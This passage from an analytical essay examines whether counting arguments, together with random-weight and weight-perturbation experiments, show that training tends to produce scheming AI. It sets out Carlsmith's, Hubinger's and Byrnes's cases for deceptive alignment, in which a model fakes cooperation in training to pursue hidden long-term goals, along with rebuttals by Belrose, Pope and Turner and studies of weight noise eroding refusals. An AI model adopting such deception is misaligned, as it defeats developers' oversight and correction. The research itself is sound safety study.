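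Then they left all the weights alone. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token, added these numbers to the logits, and always took the token with the highest total:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ.

Here ℓ is the list of logits and εᵢ is the list of random numbers for ensemble member i. Each member keeps the same εᵢ throughout every answer to every question, so its output has a constant slight bias toward some words. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

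The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with fifty voters. These experiments allowed longer answers on some tasks than the original study did, which raised the starting scores. The last column shows the results of ordinary majority voting among fifty answers sampled from the unperturbed model, with no selection.

| Task | Unperturbed | All weights, 1,000 draws | All weights, 5,000 draws | Logits only, 1,000 draws | Plain voting |
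|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 (2,000 draws) | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Perturbing only the logits matched or beat perturbing all the weights on five of the seven tasks, with a fifth as many draws. In the fairest comparison, Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 draws under the original study's conditions, on four models and seven tasks. They found no statistically significant difference in 22 of the 28 cases. Logit perturbation was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. Its large lead on MATH-500 at 1,000 draws (81.3% against 74.7%) shrank to a borderline one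 at 5,000 (72.7% against 70.0%).

The proposed explanation is that perturbed models reach answers in different ways. Their right answers tend to match while their wrong ones vary, so a vote does better than a single attempt. For a strong model, plain voting gives most of the benefit. Selection matters more for weak models, whose unfiltered answers are too unreliable to vote on. In the matched comparison on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain voting reached 24.9%, perturbing all the weights reached 33.2%, and perturbing the logits reached 40.4%.

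A short calculation connects the two kinds of perturbation. For small σ,

ℓ(x; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(x; θ) + σJ(x)ε,

where x is the input and the matrix J(x) records how fast each logit changes with each weight. To a first approximation, then, a small change in the weights is a change in the logits. Dufour and colleagues checked this on Countdown by looking at the places where a weight perturbation changed the model's preferred next token. At σ = 0.001 the approximation predicted the same new token 89.7% of the time. At 0.002 the figure was 75.9%, and at 0.004 it was 47.2%. RandOpt draws some of its perturbations at 0.002 and 0.003, so the approximation describes those less well.

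### What survives of the thicket

The volume measurements still hold if the ensemble's gains have another explanation, because solution density concerns individual perturbed models and doesn't involve voting. Dufour and colleagues even found something similar on Countdown. For most of the single weight matrices they perturbed in the first block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, between 92% and 98% of the resulting models beat the original on the selection questions.

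The case for distinct experts is much weaker. Dufour and colleagues found that the fifty best perturbations were almost as unrelated in direction as random pairs, though they should point in related directions if experts occupied a region of their own. On 200 new Countdown questions, the selected models averaged 69.7%, random perturbations 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. The best single model gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones. Averaging the weights of the selected models raised the score on the full Countdown test only from the original's 66.6% to 68.4%.

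These results don't rule out real structure near the pretrained weights. The reply's language experiments stop at 7B, while Gan and Isola measured their highest densities at 32B. The one-off success of Cendra and colleagues also suggests that a few neighbours may be unusually good.

It is also unclear how easy such models are to find. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Lžičař objects that experts can be dense without being easy to discover. Lžičař searched small subspaces of an eight-dimensional set of perturbations to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ones that did well on Countdown, and compared the results with choosing from the whole set. When both methods used the same number of queries and made all selections before testing, fixed small subspaces did better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. Selecting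 with the test answers gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice. Lžičař concludes that the outcome depends heavily on how the perturbations are selected.

### A distribution centred on a trained model

Oller and colleagues drew networks from a bell curve that contains no information about the task, whereas Gan and Isola centred theirs on θ, the product of a vast amount of training. The first kind of volume therefore measures how common competence is among networks in general, and the second measures how common it is among the close neighbours of a network that is already competent.

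Selection can be measured in bits, as Hubinger and colleagues do. At a density of 64%, finding a neighbour that does at least as well as the original takes log₂(1/0.64), or about 0.64 bits. Keeping the best 50 of 5,000 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Nobody can use this method to estimate how much selection pretraining performed, because random draws around untrained networks essentially never succeed. Most of the models in these studies had also gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests, so even more selection had taken place before the first random draw.

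If most neighbours of a pretrained model shared some goal, the most likely reason would be that the pretrained model had it too, so their sharing it would not show that the goal is common among competent networks in general. The distribution of goals among neighbours is arguably more relevant than the general one for predicting the effects of further training, which starts from the same θ. But it describes only nearby models, and further training may move θ in directions that random noise almost never takes.

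### Perturbations and dispositions

None of these studies sorts the perturbed models by goal. Gan and Isola suggest that there may be "thickets of personalities", but in language models they measured only thickets of formats and reasoning approaches. In an image generator they found "color thickets", where some perturbed models count as experts when the score rewards blue pictures because they tend to make bluish images. A preference can evidently vary among perturbed models. Estimating what share of the successful models has each goal would take a further test, like the one in which Langosco and colleagues moved a game's coin to see whether the agent still went for it.

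Some researchers have measured how random noise in a model's weights affects a cruder disposition, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of aligned models, and found the same basin shape with two measures of harmfulness and on a second set of requests. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the idea as a model being safe inside the basin and unsafe outside it.

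In more recent figures, the change looks gradual. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a standard set of harmful requests, the rate of compliance rose from 10.7% to 14.7% with the lightest noise and 16.7% with the heaviest. A second automatic judge measured a rise from 8.3% to 22.3%. Average accuracy on eleven other tasks, a measure of general ability, fell from 67.8% to 59.9% with the heaviest noise. These results show that random perturbation can shift a disposition, but they don't give a goal share, because Liu and colleagues did not first select the perturbed models that still performed well. Also, a model that refuses less often hasn't necessarily acquired a different goal.

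Broad hostility seems much harder to produce by chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a control experiment in which random vectors were injected into an otherwise unmodified model. About 0.16% of 7,000 responses were misaligned, compared with roughly 2% to 5% for models trained on insecure code. Injected vectors change the model's activations as it runs, not its weights, so the 0.16% figure does not measure how much of weight space misaligned models occupy.

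EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested whether adding random noise to a model's weights could reveal that it had been deliberately trained to be misaligned. The idea was that a scheming model's behaviour might be more fragile. Instead, the misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and the difference was too small to separate the two groups reliably.

The closest available comparison between two goals comes from models trained on narrowly harmful data. Such a model can learn to cause harm only in the situations it was trained on, or it can become malicious in general, and both fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, found the general solution "measurably more stable and more efficient". A forum post by the same team, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains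 that "stable" means the solution's performance holds up better when the researchers perturb it in chosen directions. When they removed the training term that had kept the harm narrow and continued training, the model reverted to the general solution. A solution that tolerates larger perturbations plausibly fills more of the weight space around it, so general malice may fill more of the nearby space than narrow harm does. But the team compared two solutions that training had found, and did not estimate how often random changes to the original model would produce either one.

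## What counting arguments about goals count

The experiments with random weights and random perturbations do not classify the successful policies by their goals. Proponents of counting arguments make claims about the proportions of different goals among such policies, but without sampling them. Much of the dispute is about what to count, because counting goals, counting functions and measuring volumes of weights can give very different proportions.

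### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith imagines rewarding a model for the gold coins it collects within an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. He assumes that the model has goals and understands that it is in training. It might value the coins themselves, something that nearly always goes along with them (as when the CoinRun agents ran to the right), or the reward. Or it might be a schemer that collects coins to gain power for some goal beyond the episode.

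What he calls the strict counting argument goes like this:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as the coins, a close stand-in for them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would each do, provided that scheming really is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, there are "more" schemers that perform well than non-schemers that do.
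4. Other things being equal, gradient descent will therefore select a schemer.

The simpler, older worry that aligned goals are a narrow target in a large space neglects how strongly training selects. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The strict argument partly accounts for selection by comparing only models that already earn high reward. In terms of goal shares, its conclusion is that schemers' goals together take up most of the competence volume, but no volume appears in its premises. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean some measure over it.

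Carlsmith also doubts the last step. The natural justification assumes that all the individual models earn the same reward and are equally favoured by gradient descent's inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a training method to one solution over another when both fit the data. Training would then resemble a uniform draw. Alternatively, one could treat the models as equally likely because nobody knows which ones training favours. But training might favour a whole class of models, and then the number of models in each class matters less. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in town for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide.

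Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then offset the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the calculation works only if non-schemers have some advantage in training. If both kinds of model earned exactly the same reward, the reward would not push gradient descent toward either. He thinks a difference in reward is plausible because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which could hurt its performance.

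Carlsmith is persuaded by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, if scheming is a good strategy. So without a strong additional reason to think training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming worth considering in the first place. A model could in principle perform well in order to get its developers a raise, but Carlsmith gives that little weight because only one odd goal leads to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal. Taking other considerations into account as well, he puts the overall probability at about 25% that standard training of a goal-directed system somewhat more capable than humans would produce a schemer.

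### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger argues more confidently in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. "Deceptive alignment" is his term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. He assumes that training includes so many difficult cases that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well. In the coin game, developers would keep moving the coin until an agent that merely runs right fails.

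Hubinger borrows an analogy in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal cares about other things but follows it to the letter for fear of hell. As a first pass, Hubinger counts how many possible people there are of each type. There is essentially one Christ, since only one set of values matches God's, and there are several Luthers, since there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

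Hubinger then makes the argument more concrete by dividing a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure, and a mesa-objective. All three kinds of model need about the same world model and procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of the mesa-objective's description. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective, and a Luther has to contain a reliable pointer to it. A Pascal needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. If developers train for something more complicated, the descriptions of the Christ and the Luther get longer, but the Pascal's stays the same.

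Counting and description length come together if a goal that takes K bits to describe gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ. The total weight of a class is then

W = Σ 2^(−Kᵢ),

where the sum runs over the goals i in the class. A class can be heavy because it has many members or because it has a few short ones. Hubinger approximates each class by its shortest member. Suppose the shortest aligned objective takes 40 bits and the shortest deceptive one takes 30. The deceptive class is then heavier by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Hubinger would describe the developers as ten bits "underwater", and he thinks that might be manageable. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how people train models. He says that nobody knows which figure is closer.

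Hubinger allows for one opposing consideration, speed. A Pascal must repeatedly work out that cooperating now serves its own goal later, which takes extra computation. He doubts that this will help much, because training methods that favour the least computation seem to generalise badly. The comparison also assumes that the order of events in training makes little difference to the final model, and he has a separate argument for the case where it does.

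### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope construct an argument with the same form as Carlsmith's strict one. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and gradient descent should select one of them.

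They illustrate it with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. If a function is a complete table with one answer for each pair, the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

The training set contained 992 problems. These fix 992 entries in the table and leave all the others free, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

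19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Belrose and Pope report that the fraction of these functions with over 50% accuracy on the remaining problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If one draws uniformly from the functions that fit the training problems, each unseen answer is correct with probability 1/19,999, regardless of what the training problems were. The chance of getting more than half of 100 unseen problems right is then below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. A uniform measure over functions therefore makes learning from examples impossible, since the training data carry no information about the unseen answers.

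Trained networks do generalise to new addition problems. The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, most of them bad. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if their settings are scaled properly. Researchers once took this reasoning seriously. A popular 2006 textbook pointed out that infinitely many polynomial curves pass through any set of data points, and that almost all of them are useless between and beyond the points.

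Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an objective that also rewarded doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many lay close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Without that reward, gradient descent ends up elsewhere, so it doesn't draw uniformly from the functions that fit the data.

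### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The principle seems to work for coins and dice, but they point out that people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. Applying it to a die's orientation in space instead would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. Applying it to the two possibilities "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half.

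The 2026 forum post that compared counting goals to reading areas off a Mercator map uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If one picks both endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
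- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Every method of drawing the chord is uniform over something, and the question has no answer until someone specifies which method to use. According to the post, the same is true of a "random" goal.

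One reader objected that friendly goals take up a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about spaces instead of goals. Perhaps only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to creationists' calculations of the odds of assembling a working protein by chance. Those calculations describe a process that never took place, because evolution keeps what works at each generation, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier models. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines drawing a mind at random, but it doesn't show which goals training favours. Gyges accepts that incautious developers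 could still end up with a disaster.

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that rejecting the principle of indifference outright leaves too much unexplained. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer, most people would initially put the chance that it is a particular resident, Mortimer Snodgrass, near one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't picked by a fair lottery. Belrose and Pope offer no other account of how to reason in such cases. Bertrand's paradox seems to support a weaker conclusion than theirs, which is that anyone who makes a counting argument has to justify treating the units they count as equally likely.

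### Functions, programs and weights

In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger agreed that the overfitting argument fails, but he thought it failed because Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. If some data points lie on a straight line, one could argue that there is only one way to learn the line and countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger says that "only one way" is the mistake. Many different programs draw the same line, since one can take the simplest of them and add comments that have no effect.

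Another commenter illustrated this numerically by treating a network as a one-megabyte program file, which has 8 million bits. If memorising the training data takes half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. If a general algorithm takes only one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, so there are about 2^7,992,000 files that contain it. Counted as programs, the solutions that generalise far outnumber those that memorise. A program could also run the algorithm in training and produce nonsense everywhere else, but it would need extra code to tell the two situations apart. If that code takes c bits, such programs are rarer by a factor of 2ᶜ.

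Neural networks have a similar redundancy. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, and many settings give the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. More importantly, if a function can be computed without some of the units, the weights leading out of them can be set to zero, and the weights leading into them can then take any value. A function that leaves many weights free fills more volume in weight space than one that requires a precise value for every weight. This is one reason to expect a simplicity bias, which researchers have measured in some networks.

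Hubinger said that his counting arguments had always been about parameterisations (settings of the weights), and that counting functions is never sound. Elsewhere in the discussion he described them as arguments about infinite strings of bits, which stand for programs. His critics found this hard to reconcile with the talk. Counting weights gives a vast number of Christs rather than one, because every reordering of the units gives another. When a listener at the talk asked what "model space" meant, Hubinger answered that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions. He also agreed in the discussion that nobody understands the weight space well enough to count over it effectively.

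Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, bases his criticism on that admission. He had written two papers that used counting arguments to link AI with power-seeking, and he now calls such arguments irrelevant. He says a sound version would have to estimate the volume of weights that leads to scheming and the volume that doesn't, accounting for the network's symmetries. That is far harder than listing goals, and if nobody can do it, he doesn't see how Hubinger's argument could have rested on it. One reader replied that people such as Hubinger had never endorsed the version that counts functions. Turner concludes that the existing arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary pretraining, followed by light training on human feedback, will produce schemers. He doesn't extend this conclusion to systems deliberately trained to act autonomously.

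Hubinger seems right that the overfitting example refutes only a count of functions. But a counting argument about weight settings depends on more of them leading to scheming than not. That isn't obvious, even though the same claim about goals sounds obvious. As Belrose pointed out in the same discussion, the claim about weights is empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

### What does counting add once the outcomes have weights?

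Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended Hubinger by arguing that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. In his example, the list of goals that begins with "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". The same difference can be described in terms of simplicity, because "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness".

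The arithmetic bears him out for programs. Suppose that a description needs ℓ fixed bits and can end with any n further bits. There are 2ⁿ complete versions, each with weight 2^−(ℓ+n), so their total weight is

2ⁿ × 2^−(ℓ+n) = 2^−ℓ.

Adding up all the versions gives the same result as weighing the short description alone. If specifying helpfulness takes k of the free bits, its weight is 2ᵏ times smaller. By this reasoning, counting doesn't predict overfitting, because functions that generalise also have short descriptions.

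Byrnes adds that the argument applies only to capable systems. Deceiving one's developers over a long period takes planning, and networks with that ability would be very rare in a count over all networks. But anyone asking about the goals of a powerful AI has already assumed that training produced the ability, so its rarity no longer matters. A system with that ability can perform well with almost any goal, since it can give the right answers for strategic reasons even if its goal is odd. He concedes that such deception is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that one can learn almost nothing from counting about systems that can't realistically scheme.

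A reader who reviewed the essay later asked what counting adds if simplicity sets the weights. Every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, so counting the losing tickets is enough to show that a given ticket will probably lose. But suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, yet we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that one multiplies the number of outcomes by their probabilities, and that under any measure that seems reasonable, most of the weight falls on systems that want something other than what people want. The reviewer objected that the same reasoning would rule out many of deep learning's successes. For example, putting the coin in random places in a small percentage of levels of the video game CoinRun made agents go for the coin, although countless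 stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

An appeal to simplicity can also assume its conclusion unnoticed. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", where people call a hypothesis simple just because it had a high probability to begin with. Calling schemers simple in that sense only repeats the claim that they are likely. He prefers to ask how many of a network's parameters an algorithm uses, since a network has a limited number and could use spare ones to earn more reward. He expects schemers to save few parameters, because any capable model will already have detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, and a schemer saves only on how its goal points to one of them. The equation above holds for an ideal programming language. It applies to a neural network only if descriptions that are short in that language also take up a lot of volume in the network's weights.

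### Does the success of deep learning count against scheming?

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails along with the strict one. They argue that the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, since there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, but experience has shown that overfitting doesn't deserve that weight. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

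Carlsmith accepts the comparison but not the conclusion. In his view, someone who knew nothing about how networks behave should have given overfitting substantial probability. He extends the story about Bob to a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, where Bob turns out to have gone golfing. That shows something about Bob's taste in leisure, but not that he avoided the thousand Chinese restaurants.

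He argues that the success of deep learning counts against scheming only if it reveals some property that gradient descent favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on training and test data doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. A schemer would also do well on fresh test problems, for the same strategic reasons as in training, whereas the first new test would expose an overfitted network. Simplicity is another candidate, but using it requires asking whether schemers are simpler, which is the question the counting argument was supposed to avoid.

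This seems a fair reply to the claim that one failed count discredits all others. But the hazy argument still gets all its force from our ignorance of gradient descent. Carlsmith says much the same, and would be happy to give counting arguments less attention if there is direct evidence that training disfavours schemers.

### Is a goal a separate part of the system?

Belrose and Pope also have a fallback argument for readers who want to keep some form of the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle to variables that explain the others. If X explains Y, one may perhaps spread probability evenly over X, but the probabilities for Y must then follow from those for X. For AI, this would permit an even spread over goals only if goals explain behaviour and not the other way round.

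Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that a system's goals exist separately from its patterns of behaviour. In the simplest version, one part of the system holds a goal and another part achieves whatever that goal is, so one could swap paperclips for staples and leave the rest unchanged. Belrose and Pope instead hold that talk of goals only categorises a network's patterns of behaviour, a view they call "goal reductionism". If they are right, there is no separate list of goals from which training could pick.

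One of their reasons is that a system with an interchangeable goal has to keep information that would be useful for any goal, while a system that specialises can drop most of it. Another is that an internal objective may not govern behaviour in the way the word "objective" suggests. They imagine hospital software that prompts a language model for N possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This software has an explicit objective and searches for plans that satisfy it. If N becomes enormous, they expect it to pick plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

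Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies if the dots are nearly always flies. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot explain which of these the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about which it is aiming at, and that training likewise needs only to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This is reassuring only to the extent that those situations resemble training, and they no longer did for the CoinRun agents once the coin was moved.

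Carlsmith thinks goals sometimes explain behaviour straightforwardly. For example, he books a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has some representation of that aim and of how the flight serves it. If future systems plan as people do, he sees no reason to describe their goals as mere summaries. He agrees that if they have goals only in a thinner sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. The two sides may be closer than they appear. Belrose and Pope have said they didn't mean to deny that goals describe some AI systems well, and Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide neatly into a world model, an optimiser and an objective.

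### Four spaces one could count over

The table compares four things that people have counted or proposed to count. "Equal weighting" means treating every item in the space as equally likely.

| Space | What equal weighting predicts about overfitting | Do random-weight experiments bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Practically every network overfits, whatever the training data | Yes, they can refute it |
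| Weights | No prediction without knowing how weights map to functions | Yes, they estimate volumes directly, for one architecture and one distribution |
| Programs | Mostly generalisation, because short programs leave more bits free | Only indirectly, as far as networks resemble programs |
| Goals | Nothing, because a schemer also does well on new test problems | Not unless someone sorts the successful policies by goal |

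The CartPole results refute equal weighting of functions. A function drawn uniformly would assign "left" or "right" independently to every possible observation. Since the cart and pole practically never return to exactly the same state, such a controller would in effect choose at random at each step, and it would drop the pole long before the 195 steps that count as a solution. Yet over 3% of the linear networks that Oller and colleagues drew at random solved the task. Part of the explanation is that those networks have only eight weights and can't represent most functions. That explanation is less convincing for the network that built igloos in Frostbite, which had over four million random weights.

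Even "equal weighting of weights" can mean several things. A uniform distribution over all real numbers doesn't exist, so one has to choose a range or a bell curve. Carlsmith remarks that a real computer allows only finitely many weight settings, which would permit a literal count. But the standard 32-bit format spaces its numbers unevenly. It has about as many values between 1 and 2 as between 1,000,000 and 2,000,000, and only about one in 85 of its values has a size between 0.5 and 4. A literal count would therefore consist almost entirely of networks with absurdly large or small weights, which nobody would use to start training. The distribution from which training starts is a better choice, though whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume under that distribution is a separate question.

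Random draws could in principle supply the count of weights that Turner asks for. But the only networks for which random draws often succeed are too small to hold a long-term goal. Draws practically never succeed with networks large enough to scheme, so there are no successful draws to sort by goal.

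## Why a large competence volume does not fix the share of any goal

Suppose someone could draw large networks at random until thousands succeeded at a demanding task. The success rate would give an estimate of the competence volume, but not of the share of successful networks that have each goal, because either quantity can change while the other stays the same.

### The competence volume cancels

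Let C be the set of weights whose policies are competent, and G the set of weights whose policies pursue some particular goal. The goal share is the conditional probability

P(G | C) = V(G and C) / V(C).

The competence volume appears only in the denominator. If it is 0.2, then V(G and C) can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and the goal share anywhere between 0 and 1. When we compare two goals, the denominator drops out:

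P(G₁ | C) / P(G₂ | C) = V(G₁ and C) / V(G₂ and C).

If every kind of competent policy became ten times as common, the odds between the two goals would stay the same.

Since V(G and C) equals V(G) × P(C | G), the odds between two goals among competent networks depend on how common each goal is among all random networks, competent or not, and how reliably networks with that goal succeed. If networks with either goal always succeed, selecting for success does not change the odds.

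Real training may also prefer some goals to others. Let r(G) be the probability that a successful training run produces goal G, divided by G's goal share. If training picks competent networks in proportion to their volume, r(G) is 1 for every goal. In general, the odds after training are

[V(G₁ and C) / V(G₂ and C)] × [r(G₁) / r(G₂)],

and V(C) doesn't appear here either.

Nobody seems to have argued explicitly from measurements of how common competent weights are to the goals that training produces. Oller and colleagues and Gan and Isola measured how often random draws succeed but drew no conclusion about which goals trained systems acquire. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Bensinger argue about goals or plans without relying on such measurements. The full inference is therefore a reconstruction of how the measurements might bear on goals.

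### An example with 1,024 policies

In a toy version of the coin game, the agent can meet only ten situations, and in each it moves either left or right. A policy is then a lookup table with ten entries, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. The coin lies to the right in six situations and to the left in the other four. Training uses only the first six, and a policy counts as competent if it moves towards the coin in all of them. That fixes six entries and leaves 2⁴ = 16 competent policies, which all earn the same reward in training.

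The table below gives each of the 16 an invented probability of coming up when someone draws weights at random. The other 1,008 tables share the remaining probability.

| Moves when the coin is on the left | Number of tables | Probability of each | Goal share | Share with the top two probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right ("go right") | 1 | 1/8 | 59% | 15% |
| Always left ("get the coin") | 1 | 1/32 | 15% | 59% |
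| Sometimes right, sometimes left | 14 | 1/256 | 26% (all 14) | 26% (all 14) |

The competence volume is 1/8 + 1/32 + 14/256, or about 0.211. Dividing each probability by 0.211 gives the shares. Swapping the probabilities of "go right" and "get the coin" leaves the sum at 0.211 but reverses which goal is more likely. Someone who recorded only how often random draws pass the training test would get about 21% either way.

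The volume can also change while the shares stay the same. If all 16 probabilities were a million times smaller, competent policies would be extremely rare, but 59% of them would still go right.

Suppose next that training gives "get the coin" four times as much weight per unit of volume as it gives every other table. The two named goals are then equally likely, at 41% each, and the mixed tables fall to 18%.

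Adding one of the four left-hand situations to training has a larger effect. It rules out "go right" and half of the mixed tables, so the competence volume falls from 0.211 to 0.059. The share of "get the coin" rises from 15% to 53% because the added situation excludes a rival goal. If it had reduced the volume just as much by excluding the same fraction of every kind of policy, the share would have stayed at 15%.

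### How far selection can raise a goal's probability

Abundance does limit how much selecting for competence can change the mix of goals. The competent networks that pursue G are only some of the networks that pursue G, so

P(G | C) ≤ V(G) / V(C).

If 4% of randomly drawn networks are competent, selecting for competence can multiply a goal's probability by at most 1/0.04 = 25. So if one in a million random networks pursues a goal, at most one in 40,000 competent networks pursues it.

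In bits, selecting for competence amounts to b = log₂(1/V(C)), and the limit becomes

P(G | C) ≤ 2ᵇ × V(G).

Each bit can at most double a goal's probability. At a competence volume of 4%, b is about 4.6 bits. In the coin example, b is about 2.2 bits, so a goal's probability can rise by a factor of at most 4.7. The probabilities of both named goals rise by this maximum factor, from 1/8 to 59% and from 1/32 to 15%, because each goal always leads to success in training. The probability of a goal that sometimes leads to failure rises by less.

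The limit is tightest for the neighbours of a large pretrained model. Gan and Isola found that 64% of random perturbations left their largest model at least as good at grade-school word problems as before. Picking at random from that 64%, rather than from all the neighbours, can make any disposition at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as common. If one neighbour in a thousand had some dangerous goal, at most about 1.6 in a thousand of the successful ones would.

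There is also a lower limit,

P(G | C) ≥ 1 − (1 − V(G)) / V(C).

If 90% of all neighbours shared a goal, at least 84% of the successful ones would share it too. These limits hold for random selection, but gradient descent from the same pretrained weights could favour a goal by a further factor r(G).

When competence is astronomically rare, the upper limit does not constrain a goal's share of competent networks. If one random network in 10¹⁰⁰ is competent, a goal that one in 10⁵⁰ pursues could still appear in every competent network. Rarity permits such a large increase in the goal's share but doesn't guarantee it. The limit also requires an estimate of V(G), which nobody has measured for a long-term goal in a network large enough to have one. The limit is therefore strong mainly on tasks that random networks often solve, where few people worry about goals.

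### What each use of abundance still needs

A single linear CartPole controller proves that competence at that task doesn't require an internal goal, so this claim doesn't depend on the volume of competent policies.

Abundance does help with the stronger claim that a competent system probably has no internal goal. Let O be the set of weights that carry out an internal search guided by an objective. The upper limit gives

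P(O | C) ≤ V(O) / V(C),

so if competence is common and internal search is rare, few competent networks can be searching. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of random networks solve a task and one in 100,000 searches internally. Then at most one solver in 3,000 does so.

This argument is valid, but it also assumes that internal search is much rarer than competence under the same distribution, and that training does not favour search by a large factor. The first assumption is easy to accept for CartPole but becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. If success requires long-range planning, competent networks may be as rare as networks that plan, and they may be the same networks.

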